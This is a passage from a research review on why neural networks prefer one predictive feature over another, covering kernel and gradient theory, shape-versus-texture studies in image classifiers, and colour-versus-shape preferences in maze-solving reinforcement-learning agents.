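A training step that reduces the error on one example also changes the network's output on other examples. The neural tangent kernel measures how much. To compute it for two inputs, a researcher lists how sensitive the output for each input is to every weight in the network, and takes the dot product of the two lists. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel barely changes. Researchers can then use the kernel and the data to work out what the network will learn, without training it.

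The kernel and the data determine a set of functions, called eigenfunctions, that the network learns independently of one another. If the network minimises squared error, the error along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue Λ shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηΛt), where η is the learning rate and t is the training time. The network therefore learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first.

Hermann and colleagues used this theory to explain the bias in their artificial data, where each feature has an amplification α and an average value μ among positive examples. They compared linear networks with networks of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. To make the mathematics tractable, they assumed that the network has two fully connected layers and that the examples within each class vary very little. They also replaced part of the ReLU kernel with a quadratic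 approximation.

They then asked how much the network's predictions would change if one feature's amplification changed slightly, ignoring any change in the overall scale of the predictions. A network relies more on the feature to which it is more sensitive in this sense.

A linear network has only one eigenfunction with a non-zero eigenvalue. Changing a feature's amplification multiplies that function by a constant, which the measure ignores, so the network is equally insensitive to both features. A ReLU network has two such eigenfunctions, and changing one feature's amplification alters the proportions in which the network mixes them. The difference between its sensitivity to the proxy, ζ_s, and to the core feature, ζ_c, is

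|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = 5670 (α_s α_c μ_s μ_c)⁸ (α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²) / (α_s²μ_s² + α_c²μ_c²)⁹

Only the bracket with the minus sign can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. If the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9 and the proxy 0.85, a ReLU network would be more sensitive to the less reliable proxy once the proxy's amplification was about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

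If the two features have equal amplification and equal predictivity, the difference is zero, so the theory predicts no remaining preference when amplification is the measure of difficulty. This is because the kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of inputs and the angles between them, which makes two features that differ only in direction interchangeable. The theorem does not cover nesting. It also does not cover convolutional networks, for which colour and shape are not interchangeable.

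The theory also gives the direction of the bias much more clearly than its size. The formula describes the ninth derivative of the change in predictions, and the first eight are the same for both features. The assumption of little spread is also awkward because it makes both features predict the label almost perfectly, whatever their averages.

The result for linear networks depends on how Hermann and colleagues measure reliance. The single eigenfunction gives each feature's hidden number a weight proportional to α²μ, so doubling the proxy's amplification would quadruple its weight. Under the measure they used in their experiments, this would count as a bias. But the linear networks they trained had little bias, probably because real data have enough spread for further training to correct the weights.

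Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of small spread "somewhat risky". They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters of unequal size, such as a large group of images with the shortcut and a small group without it. If the clusters lie in perpendicular directions and all have spread σ², the trained network gives cluster k a weight of size

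π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data and ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero. Suppose two clusters at distance 1 make up 90% and 10% of the data. With a spread of 0.01, their weights are 0.99 and 0.91. With a spread of 0.5, they are 0.64 and 0.17, so the larger cluster has nearly four times as much influence.

This concerns how many examples support a feature, not how strongly the feature appears in each one, so it does not contradict the theorem for linear networks. But it means matching amplification is not enough if more examples support one feature than the other. On fully ambiguous data the two features always occur together, so the problem arises only when the researcher adds examples that separate them.

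### Gradients at the start of training

Qiu and colleagues attribute the advantage of simple features to the size of the first training step. Their argument applies to parities, which multiply several bits together.

A ReLU unit whose weights are all 1 is active when most of its input bits are +1, so in effect it takes a majority vote. The gradient on the weight for bit x_j depends on the average of y·x_j over the examples that activate the unit, where y is the label. If the label is a parity of c bits and x_j is one of them, multiplying by x_j cancels that bit and leaves a product of c − 1 bits. If x_j is not one of them, multiplying by it gives a product of c + 1 bits. The gradient is therefore large if a majority vote correlates well with that product.

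Let ξ_k be the correlation between the majority vote of n bits and the product of k of them. It shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). With 21 bits, its size is about 0.176 for one bit and 0.009 for the product of three. Qiu and colleagues calculate how far the gradient on each kind of bit differs from the gradient on irrelevant bits:

proxy bits: −(λ − ½)(ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1))

core bits: −½(ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1))

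Here s and c are the degrees of the proxy and the core feature, and λ is the probability that they agree. When λ is ½, the proxy is unrelated to the label and its gap is zero. The proxy's gap is the larger of the two only if

λ > ½ + ½ |ξ_(c−1) − ξ_(c+1)| / |ξ_(s−1) − ξ_(s+1)|

For inputs of 21 bits, the exact values of ξ give these thresholds:

| Degree of proxy | Degree of core feature | Agreement needed for the proxy to have the larger gap |
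|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 53% |
| 4 | 6 | 60% |
| 8 | 10 | 82% |
| 8 | 8 | never; the two tie at 100% |

A network would therefore begin to learn a two-digit number on a door frame before a four-digit number on a plate, even if the two agreed only slightly more often than chance.

The initial gradient explains only part of what happens during training. Qiu and colleagues also show that once part of the network has learned the proxy as well as possible, the gradient towards the core feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the proxy. This factor is 0.64 when λ is 0.8, 0.36 at 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99, which fits the steep rise in training time they observed at high correlations. On fully ambiguous data the factor is zero, because the proxy leaves no errors to learn from.

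Their calculations cover separate moments in training and assume the network has reached a certain state at each one. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow a two-layer ReLU network throughout training. The core feature is a parity of two bits, and the proxy is a single bit. The weights for the proxy grow exponentially at first. Their growth slows once the network confidently classifies the examples on which the features agree, but the weights for the core feature stay small.

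LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the features disagree rarely enough, the network becomes almost perfectly accurate when they agree and almost always wrong when they disagree. The proof assumes that the share of disagreements in the data falls faster than 1/log d as the number of input bits, d, increases. The result holds even with roughly as many examples as the network would need to learn the core feature if it were the only feature. A network could therefore pass a single-feature control and still ignore that feature when an easier one is present. Simulations suggest that if disagreements remain a fixed share of the data, the network eventually learns the core feature too, without forgetting the proxy.

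When two parities have the same degree and always agree, their initial gradients are the same size on average. If degree is the measure of difficulty, the theory therefore predicts no overall preference between them. A single network may still follow one feature almost exclusively, because its random starting weights can give that feature a small lead, and learning it removes the errors from which the network would have learned the other. An experimenter would need many runs to distinguish a chance lead from an overall preference. The same process could turn a slight mismatch in difficulty into a large difference in behaviour.

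A network may learn two types of rule at different speeds even if their gradients are equal at the start. Learning part of a staircase makes the rest easier to learn, but this is not true of a parity, so the network could learn the staircase faster after the first step. The training algorithm also matters. Adam largely cancels differences in gradient size, which might be one reason it learned complex features more readily than SGD did.

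### The number of networks that use each feature

Training finds one of a vast number of weight settings that fit the data. If many more of those settings rely on colour than on shape, the network may end up using colour simply because those settings are easier to find.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, tested this idea on pictures of simple objects that vary in colour, size ("scale"), shape and orientation. They modelled their design on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people must work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number. In the training images, each of three classes had its own colour, scale, shape and orientation, so any one cue was enough to classify every image. The test images combined the cues in every possible way. The researchers scored each network's answers four times, treating a different cue as correct each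 time.

The researchers trained three types of network: a fully connected network, a convolutional network called ResNet20, and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches. All three relied mainly on colour, and the results varied little over ten runs. The fully connected network and the transformer scored close to 100% for colour and about 33% for the other cues, as they would if they used only colour. ResNet20 also used the other cues a little, scale most, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers left colour out, the networks relied mainly on scale.

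To compare the solutions, Scimeca and colleagues first trained networks to use the less popular cues, using images in which only the chosen cue matched the label. They then examined how ResNet20's error on the ambiguous images changed as they moved its weights away from each solution. The error stayed low over a wide area around the colour solution but rose sharply around the orientation solution.

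To measure how far each solution's influence extends, they added random changes of increasing size to the weights, retrained the network on the ambiguous images, and recorded when it stopped using the original cue. Networks that started near the colour solution returned to colour even after large changes. Those that started near one of the other solutions gradually switched to colour as the changes grew. They also found a continuous path of weight settings from the colour solution to the orientation solution, along which the network kept fitting the ambiguous images. Networks on this path used colour until close to the orientation end.

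Scimeca and colleagues attribute these differences to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. Nobody can compute it exactly, so they approximated it by the number of parameters in the smallest version of ResNet20 that could learn a cue with less than 1% training error:

| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank in ResNet20's choices | Rank by distance before the network switched cue |
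|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

The estimated complexities rank the cues in the same order as the network's preferences. The distances give mostly the same order but swap scale and shape, so abundance as measured here does not fully explain the preferences.

The link between complexity and abundance comes from earlier work on networks with random weights. It gives an approximate upper limit on the probability that such a network computes a function f:

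P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that do not depend on f. Under this formula, complex functions must be rare, while simple ones can be common but need not be.

The cues in this experiment were equally predictive, but orientation was much more difficult, needing more than 200 times as many parameters as colour. The results therefore cannot show whether networks would still prefer one cue if both were equally difficult. The theory does not settle this either, because two rules of equal complexity have the same upper limit on their probability, but one could be close to the limit and the other far below it. A preference could still remain after a researcher matched description length or parameter count.

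If the researcher could match the number of solutions itself, drawing weights at random would favour neither rule. But training starts from small weights and follows gradients, so it could still reach one rule's solutions more often than the other's.

### What pretraining leaves behind

Most of these arguments concern networks that start from random weights, but language models are usually pretrained before an experiment begins. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) derive exactly how pretraining affects which features a very simple model, the diagonal linear network, favors during fine-tuning.

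In this network, each input number has its own path to the output. The network multiplies each input by a first-layer weight and then a second-layer weight, and adds up the results. Each path has a positive and a negative branch so that the output can start at zero. The total multiplier for an input is its coefficient. The researchers pretrain the network on one task, keep the first-layer weights, reset the second-layer weights to a common value γ, and fine-tune on another task.

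Many sets of coefficients may fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Anguita and colleagues prove that the network ends up with the set that has the lowest total penalty, and that the penalty for using input d depends on a quantity k_d:

√k_d = 2c(1 + r)(1 + √(1 + (b_d/c)²)) + γ²

Here b_d is the input's coefficient after pretraining, c is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and r, which lies between −1 and 1, describes the relative initial scales of the two layers. A higher k_d makes an input easier for the network to use. Inputs that mattered in pretraining have larger coefficients, which gives them an advantage in fine-tuning.

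Suppose the delivery robot receives the paint and the mark as two input numbers of equal size. On ambiguous data they are always identical, so only the sum of their coefficients affects the robot's output. The penalty is lowest when the two coefficients are proportional to √k_d. If neither input mattered in pretraining, the robot relies on both equally. If pretraining instead gave the paint a coefficient of 1 and the mark a coefficient of 0, with c = 0.001 and γ = 0, the paint's coefficient after fine-tuning is about 500 times the mark's, and the robot follows the paint whenever the two disagree.

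The starting scales can remove this effect. If γ is 10 instead of 0, the γ² term outweighs everything else and the robot relies on the two inputs almost equally. A very large c has the same result. Anguita and colleagues identify another limit, with r close to −1 and γ close to 0, in which the penalty is the sum of the absolute sizes of the coefficients. In that limit, every split of a positive total between the paint and the mark has the same penalty as long as neither coefficient is negative, so even a small remaining difference could decide the outcome.

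To see whether these scales matter in realistic networks, the researchers pretrained a convolutional network on 98 of the 100 classes in an image dataset and fine-tuned it on the other two. Changing the scales affected its accuracy on new images broadly as the theory predicts. The researchers did not test which of two equally predictive features the network relied on, so their theorem's prediction about the robot still needs an experimental test.

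The theorem implies that the features in a matched experiment must be equally easy for the pretrained network. The paint and the mark are equally simple as inputs, and a new network would treat them alike, but the pretrained robot strongly prefers one. A researcher who matched them by amplification or by the length of their rules would miss the cause of this preference. Measuring codelength by fine-tuning the pretrained network on each feature separately should reveal it, because the mark is harder to use even when it appears alone. If both features have the same k_d, the theorem predicts no preference. An approximate match is less secure, because a large γ can hide a real difference left by pretraining, which would matter again if a researcher reset the output layer to smaller weights.

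## Shape against texture in image classifiers

A widely cited result is that image classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people use shape. It comes from a disagreement test on networks trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The test images contained far more texture than shape. When other researchers reduced the texture, the same kind of network mostly chose shape without retraining.

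### The cue-conflict test

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) built images that combine the shape of one class with the texture of another. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 classes such as cat, bottle and truck, and 48 pictures of textures, three for each class. A texture might be a patch of elephant skin or, for bottles, a picture of many bottles. They then used style transfer, an algorithm that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another, to produce 1,280 test images, including cats with elephant skin.

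Their shape score is the percentage of answers that name the shape's class, out of those that name either the shape's class or the texture's class. People scored 95.9%. Four convolutional networks scored much lower: 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

The researchers had checked that all four networks recognised every source image, but this was a weak single-feature control for shape because the photographs also showed the objects' textures. The networks did much worse than people on black silhouettes of the objects, and the gap was even larger for line drawings. This may be partly because the networks had never seen such images in training. Still, their low shape scores could partly reflect trouble recognising a shape without its usual texture.

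Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which each photograph had the texture of a randomly chosen painting, and the network's shape score rose from 22% to 81%. They concluded that the bias toward texture came from the ImageNet training data, not from the design of the networks.

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested how easily new networks learn shape and texture. They used images in which the two conflicted, trained some networks to name the shape and others to name the texture, and varied the amount of training data. The fairest comparison used Navon figures, which are large letters made of small copies of a different letter. The large letter served as the shape and the small ones as the texture, so the two cues differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the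 large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet also needed less data and less training to learn it.

This comes close to measuring codelength, since it tracks accuracy as the training set grows. But it does not show which letter a network would use if both letters predicted the label. Finding out would require training the network on figures where both do, then testing it on figures where the two letters indicate different labels.

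Hermann and colleagues traced part of the bias to random cropping, a routine step in training that often cuts off the object's outline. Using central crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape score from 19.5% to 28.4%. A combination of larger random crops, blur, noise, colour distortion and longer training raised it to 62.2%, but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%.

### Exchanging the sizes of the cues

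*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (Wolff and Wolff, 2022) proposes that networks rely on whichever cue has the stronger signal, which in images is roughly the number of pixels the cue takes up. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, who also ran an experiment on pixel footprint, would call this difference in signal a difference in availability.

The Wolffs drew ten simple features: three shapes (a triangle, a square and a plus sign), three textures (banded, blocky and wavy) and four colours (each shown as a filled circle). Every class consisted of two features on a black background. One class might contain a plus sign and a banded patch, and another a blue circle and a triangle. Either feature was enough to identify the class, so the training data were ambiguous. An image with a plus sign and a blue circle then forced the network to choose between the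 two classes.

Ten features form 45 pairs. The Wolffs divided them into nine datasets of five classes, with each feature appearing once per dataset, and trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset. They tested every network on all 45 pairs and recorded how often it chose each feature's class when that feature was present. They averaged the results over five training runs.

In the first version, one shape, one texture and one colour were large, another of each was small, and the remaining four features were in between. The more pixels a feature had, the more often the networks chose it, whatever its type. The Wolffs then swapped the sizes of the large and small features and trained new networks, and the ranking reversed. They report that the networks showed no preference for shape, texture or colour when the pixel counts were equal, but elsewhere they claim only "no strong preference", which allows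 for a weak one.

Exchanging which cue is stronger, or a reversal check, is useful because it does not require a common scale of difficulty. Suppose the delivery robot trains on doors with a large area of paint and a small mark, and follows the paint in 95% of conflicts. Its designers then train new robots on doors with a small area of paint and a large mark. There are three main possibilities:

- The new robots follow the mark 95% of the time. Size explains the choice.
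- They still follow the paint 95% of the time. Size makes no difference, and the paint has some other advantage.
- They follow the mark only 70% of the time. Size matters, but the paint keeps an advantage. If the two influences add up on a log-odds scale, the robots would follow the paint about 74% of the time at equal sizes.

The check balances only the property that the designers swap, and it relies on extra size helping both cues equally. Extra size may help texture more than shape, because a larger patch of texture contains more repetitions of its pattern, while enlarging a triangle doesn't add more triangles.

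Besides responding to size, the networks chose the blue circle less often when its hue varied more between images, when its colour was closer to the green circle's, or when it was missing from some training images of its class. The Wolffs summarise their results in a formula that subtracts these three kinds of "noise" from signal. But the formula has no weights or common units, so it cannot be used to predict how much extra variation would cancel out a given number of extra pixels.

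### The original images with less texture

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, including the background, while the shape stays in one part of it. The Wolffs therefore edited the cue-conflict images and showed them to an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The last two columns below follow from the first two and give shape and texture answers as percentages of all images:

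| Test images | Shape score | Classified by either cue | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14.1% | 51.7% |
| Object on a landscape | 55.2% | 58.8% | 32.5% | 26.3% |
| Object on white | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44.0% | 22.3% |
| Object on white, half size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50.1% | 7.0% |
| Object on white, quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38.0% | 4.7% |

Masking the background with white tripled the number of shape answers and barely changed the share of images that the network classified by either cue. This is strong evidence that the textured background had caused many of the original answers. Shrinking the object to half size also raised the shape score, which depends only on the ratio of shape to texture answers. Shape answers rose by only six percentage points, so the score rose mostly because the texture became harder to recognise. At quarter size,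 the score still rose even though shape answers fell by twelve points, so the score alone does not reveal this loss.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) also faded out the background and found that every network they tested chose shape more often. Using a method modelled on experiments with children, they checked whether a network's internal representation of each image was closer to its representation of an image with the same shape or one with the same texture. ResNet-50 chose shape 2% of the time with the full background and slightly more than half the time with a white one. Several other networks reached 70–80%.

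An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape quite often, which suggests that some of these choices depended on overlapping pixels. When Tartaglini and colleagues checked this by moving the objects to random positions, all the networks still chose shape more often than texture. With unfamiliar shapes and textures, however, they chose shape less often, and some chose texture more often than shape when the objects were large.

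### Different ways to equalise shape and texture

The Wolffs' ResNet-50 scored from 21% to 89% depending on how they edited the images, and the design doesn't show which version treats the two cues equally. Masking may overcorrect, because a white background removes texture and also makes the outline clearer. The lower score on landscapes fits this explanation, although a landscape also adds distracting content. Shrinking the object also favours shape because, as the Wolffs point out, halving its width leaves a quarter of its area for texture but half the length of its outline.

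Networks can prefer texture even when it is confined to the object. Geirhos and colleagues had also filled plain silhouettes with textures, on a white background, and their networks still leaned towards texture, though less strongly. The Wolffs attribute the difference to contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, which style transfer keeps and a filled silhouette loses. Tartaglini and colleagues add that a cutout from another picture may contain recognisable parts of a different object. Both explanations are plausible, and both imply that whether a network appears to prefer shape or texture depends on how researchers make the images.

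Equal pixel counts don't guarantee equal difficulty either, as Wolnitza and Dellen's symbols and dot patterns showed. In a more extreme case, the Wolffs repeated an earlier experiment in which a single pixel, placed differently for each class, accompanied every handwritten digit in training. The network relied on that pixel and could hardly classify digits without it, although each digit covered many more pixels. When the Wolffs kept only training digits that closely resembled the average for their class, the network learned the digits and ignored the pixel. Evidently, a single pixel can be easier to learn than a much larger shape if the shape varies within each class and the pixel doesn't.

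Another approach is to equalise how well people and networks recognise each cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked people to name the shapes and textures in the original test images. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, people scored 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures. The human preference for shape in these images may therefore also be partly due to the textures being harder to recognise. Images that contain too much texture for a fair test of networks may contain textures that people cannot identify.

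Kim and colleagues built 6,000 new images in which people could recognise both shape and texture more reliably. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct class among all possible answers, then calculated texture's share of the combined shape and texture score. ResNet-50's texture share was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the original images, so it recognises the two about equally well in the new images. But because these images present shape and texture separately, with different classes for each, the test is closer to a pair of single-feature controls than to a disagreement test.

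### Removing one feature at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the cue-conflict design. They object that the "texture" in the images also includes colour and pieces of shape, and that it fills the background as well as the object. They also object that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

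They also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A delivery robot might learn both the paint and the mark, and follow the paint whenever the two conflict. If it could still find the right rooms by the mark after someone painted every door white, it would strongly prefer the paint but rely on it very little.

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues took 800 ordinary photographs from 16 classes and weakened one feature at a time:

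- For global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, such as the form of an object's parts, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- For texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges.
- For colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs:

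| | Global shape weakened | Local shape weakened | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on images and captions | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

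Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the differences between them also show how much depends on training. The training images matter too, since networks trained on satellite and aerial images relied much more on texture.

These results contradict the original finding less than the paper's title suggests. Geirhos and colleagues contrasted local textures with global object shapes. The standard ResNet-50 lost slightly less accuracy without global shape than without texture. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether small pieces of an object count as shape or texture.

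The larger problem is that the alterations differ in strength. By the researchers' own image measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the edges from a shuffled image onto the unshuffled photograph. With an 8 × 8 grid, this alone reduced the standard ResNet-50 to 54% of its normal accuracy, compared with 7% after shuffling. The edges could therefore account for about half of shuffling's effect in that network, although drawing them also disturbs the shape a little.

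### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, reply that losses of accuracy are comparable only if the alterations remove similar amounts of information about the class. They measure this with a Semantic Degradation Index:

SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_clean

J measures how well the classes separate. It is the spread between class averages divided by the spread of images within each class, computed on fixed image features that do not come from the networks under test. If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, the SDI is 0.4.

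Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and shape with a smooth distortion that bends the image without cutting it up. They varied the strength of both and compared the results at similar SDI values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. This suggests that they rely more on texture, so matching the damage apparently reversed the conclusion again.

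However, Jiang and colleagues had also changed the alterations themselves. Before any matching by SDI, at one representative strength of each alteration, four of the five networks lost more accuracy from blur than from distortion. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. The new alterations may therefore explain much of the reversal. Blur also damages edges more than the bilateral filter does, so some of the loss they attribute to texture may come from damage to shape. Two alterations with the same SDI may also reduce a particular network's accuracy by different amounts, because the network may use features that the index does not measure. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks and image features they chose.

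### Texture in ordinary photographs

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, agree that cue-conflict images contain an "overwhelming amount of texture", but argue that texture is important using other evidence. They recorded which objects a network identified in pictures of pure texture, then used the results to label the textures in ordinary photographs. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with the usual texture for their class and photographs with other textures. They also examined natural adversarial examples, which are unedited photographs that networks confidently misclassify. More than 90% of these did not have the usual texture for their correct class.

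This evidence avoids the overloaded backgrounds, but it is partly circular. Hoak and colleagues label a photograph's texture by comparing the network's answers for that photograph with its answers for pure textures. If the network mistakes a snake for a honeycomb for any reason, including the snake's shape, the method will tend to give the photograph a texture that the network associates with honeycombs, and the mistake will then count as caused by texture. People who chose from four possible textures agreed with the method's label 61% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance, so the labels partly reflect what is visible. Repeating the comparison with people's labels would show how much of the difference in accuracy remains when the network doesn't choose the labels.

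## Colour against shape in reinforcement-learning agents

The dispute over shape and texture has a parallel in reinforcement learning, over shape and colour. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a yellow line in a maze, and the agents later sought yellow objects rather than lines. Two later studies with many more agents complicate this result. One attributes much of the apparent preference for colour to how computers store images, and the other finds that shape usually outweighs colour.

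### The yellow line

The agent saw the maze from above and earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line. Unlike the coin in CoinRun, the line appeared in a random place in each level, so the agent could not rely on position. Colour and shape identified the goal equally well. In the disagreement test, each maze contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent took the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

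This count leaves out trials in which the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Mazes in which the gem blocks the only route to the line matter just as much, because an agent heading for the line will touch the gem first. Langosco and colleagues do not mention excluding these mazes, so the layout may account for some of the 89%.

Another problem is that the agent often could not see both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 hid lines about 50% of the time and gems about 20%. With 25 squares along each side of the maze, each square became two or three pixels wide. Any object still visible was only one to four coloured pixels, which left little shape to recognise.

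If lines and gems vanish independently, the agent sees both in 40% of mazes, only the gem in another 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%. An agent that had no preference and went to whatever it could see would take the gem about 65% of the time. The vanishing lines therefore weaken the result considerably, but probably don't explain all of it.

The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels. If anything, both flaws should have made the gem less attractive to an agent seeking the original yellow.

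### A thousand agents in smaller mazes

Ramanauskas and Şimşek rebuilt the experiment with these changes:

- They redrew the line and the gem in eight pure colours, so that a yellow gem had exactly the same yellow as a yellow line.
- They made every maze five squares by five, which kept both objects visible.
- They removed dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other.
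- They ended each test as soon as the agent touched either object.

The smaller mazes also cut the training time for one agent from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to 40 minutes, so the researchers could train more than 1,000 agents and test them in more than 10 million episodes. In most experiments they trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

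They also measured how often an agent touches an object by accident. An agent in a maze with a yellow line and an invisible object stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time on its way to the line. They therefore treated 80% as a full preference. If an agent heads for the gem in a share q of the mazes, it should reach the gem first in a share of about

0.2 + 0.6q

An agent that takes the gem 70% of the time is therefore heading for it in about 83% of mazes.

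A colour preference still appeared after the corrections. Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line and remained competent, although several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this change, because neither line was yellow.

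### Seeing through one colour channel

The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Pure yellow has the highest value in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one. A network can therefore find a yellow line using the red channel alone or the green channel alone, and both methods work equally well in training. They come apart in the test:

| Object on a black background | In the red channel | In the green channel |
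|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | a line | a line |
| Yellow gem | a gem | a gem |
| Red line | a line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | a line |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect the red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green instead, the agent detects both objects and can go to the line. For an agent that relies on the red channel, the two cases are reversed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the agents' behaviour comes mainly from an arbitrary choice of channel.

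Their explanation still allows shape to have some effect. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that responded only to that brightness should not favour the line. Many agents did favour it, which suggests that they had learned something about shape and used it when they could see both objects.

The background affected which colour channel the agents relied on. The original mazes had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels, so the yellow line probably stood out better in some channels than in others. When the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, where a yellow line looks the same in the red and green channels, the results for red and green lines became much more similar. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, about as many of these agents preferred red as green, and many had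 no strong preference.

This is close to a matched experiment. On a black background, agents can find the goal almost equally easily using either channel, and which one an agent uses appears to depend on the random seed. On the textured backgrounds, one channel may have had an advantage, which would explain why most agents used the same one.

The channels only partly explain the agents' preferences. Agents that preferred the green line to the red line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts, but this accounted for only 56% of the variation between agents. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, but also preferred the red line to the gem.

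Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains the goal. A yellow line and a red gem are equally bright in that channel, so the researchers expected the agents to choose the line. Instead, about half pursued each object, which the researchers could not explain. The green in the yellow line may have put some agents off. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green or blue one, some took the red line more than 80% of the time. This is more often than accidental contact should allow, so they may have been avoiding the other line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that these agents perceived it as a wall.

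Some behaviours were very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Finding out what a learner tends to learn requires repeated training runs, because testing one agent in more mazes only measures that agent's behaviour more precisely.

### Estimating the strength of each feature

Brown and Young tested many colours and shapes instead of a single pair. Their agents learned to reach one object, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Each maze square was 16 pixels wide, so the shapes were recognisable. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, for a total of 108 agents.

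The tests added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Brown and Young placed every agent in 100 mazes with each pair and recorded which object it reached first, if any. They then gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. If two objects have scores V_A and V_B, the probability that the agent chooses A is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

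A lead of 100 points, for example, means the agent should choose A 64% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and includes 190 agents trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents' choices were therefore consistent enough to describe as preferences, even though training had never required them to choose between most of these objects.

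Shape usually mattered more than colour, but the result depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black was the weakest feature, probably because the walls were also black.

Brown and Young built a simple model to predict such preferences from an agent's training. It describes each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A second list, w, contains ten numbers that the agent learns. The object's value to the agent is φ · Sw, where S is a *saliency matrix*. This matrix determines how quickly training on an object adds to the value of each of its features, and how much that training changes the value of other features.

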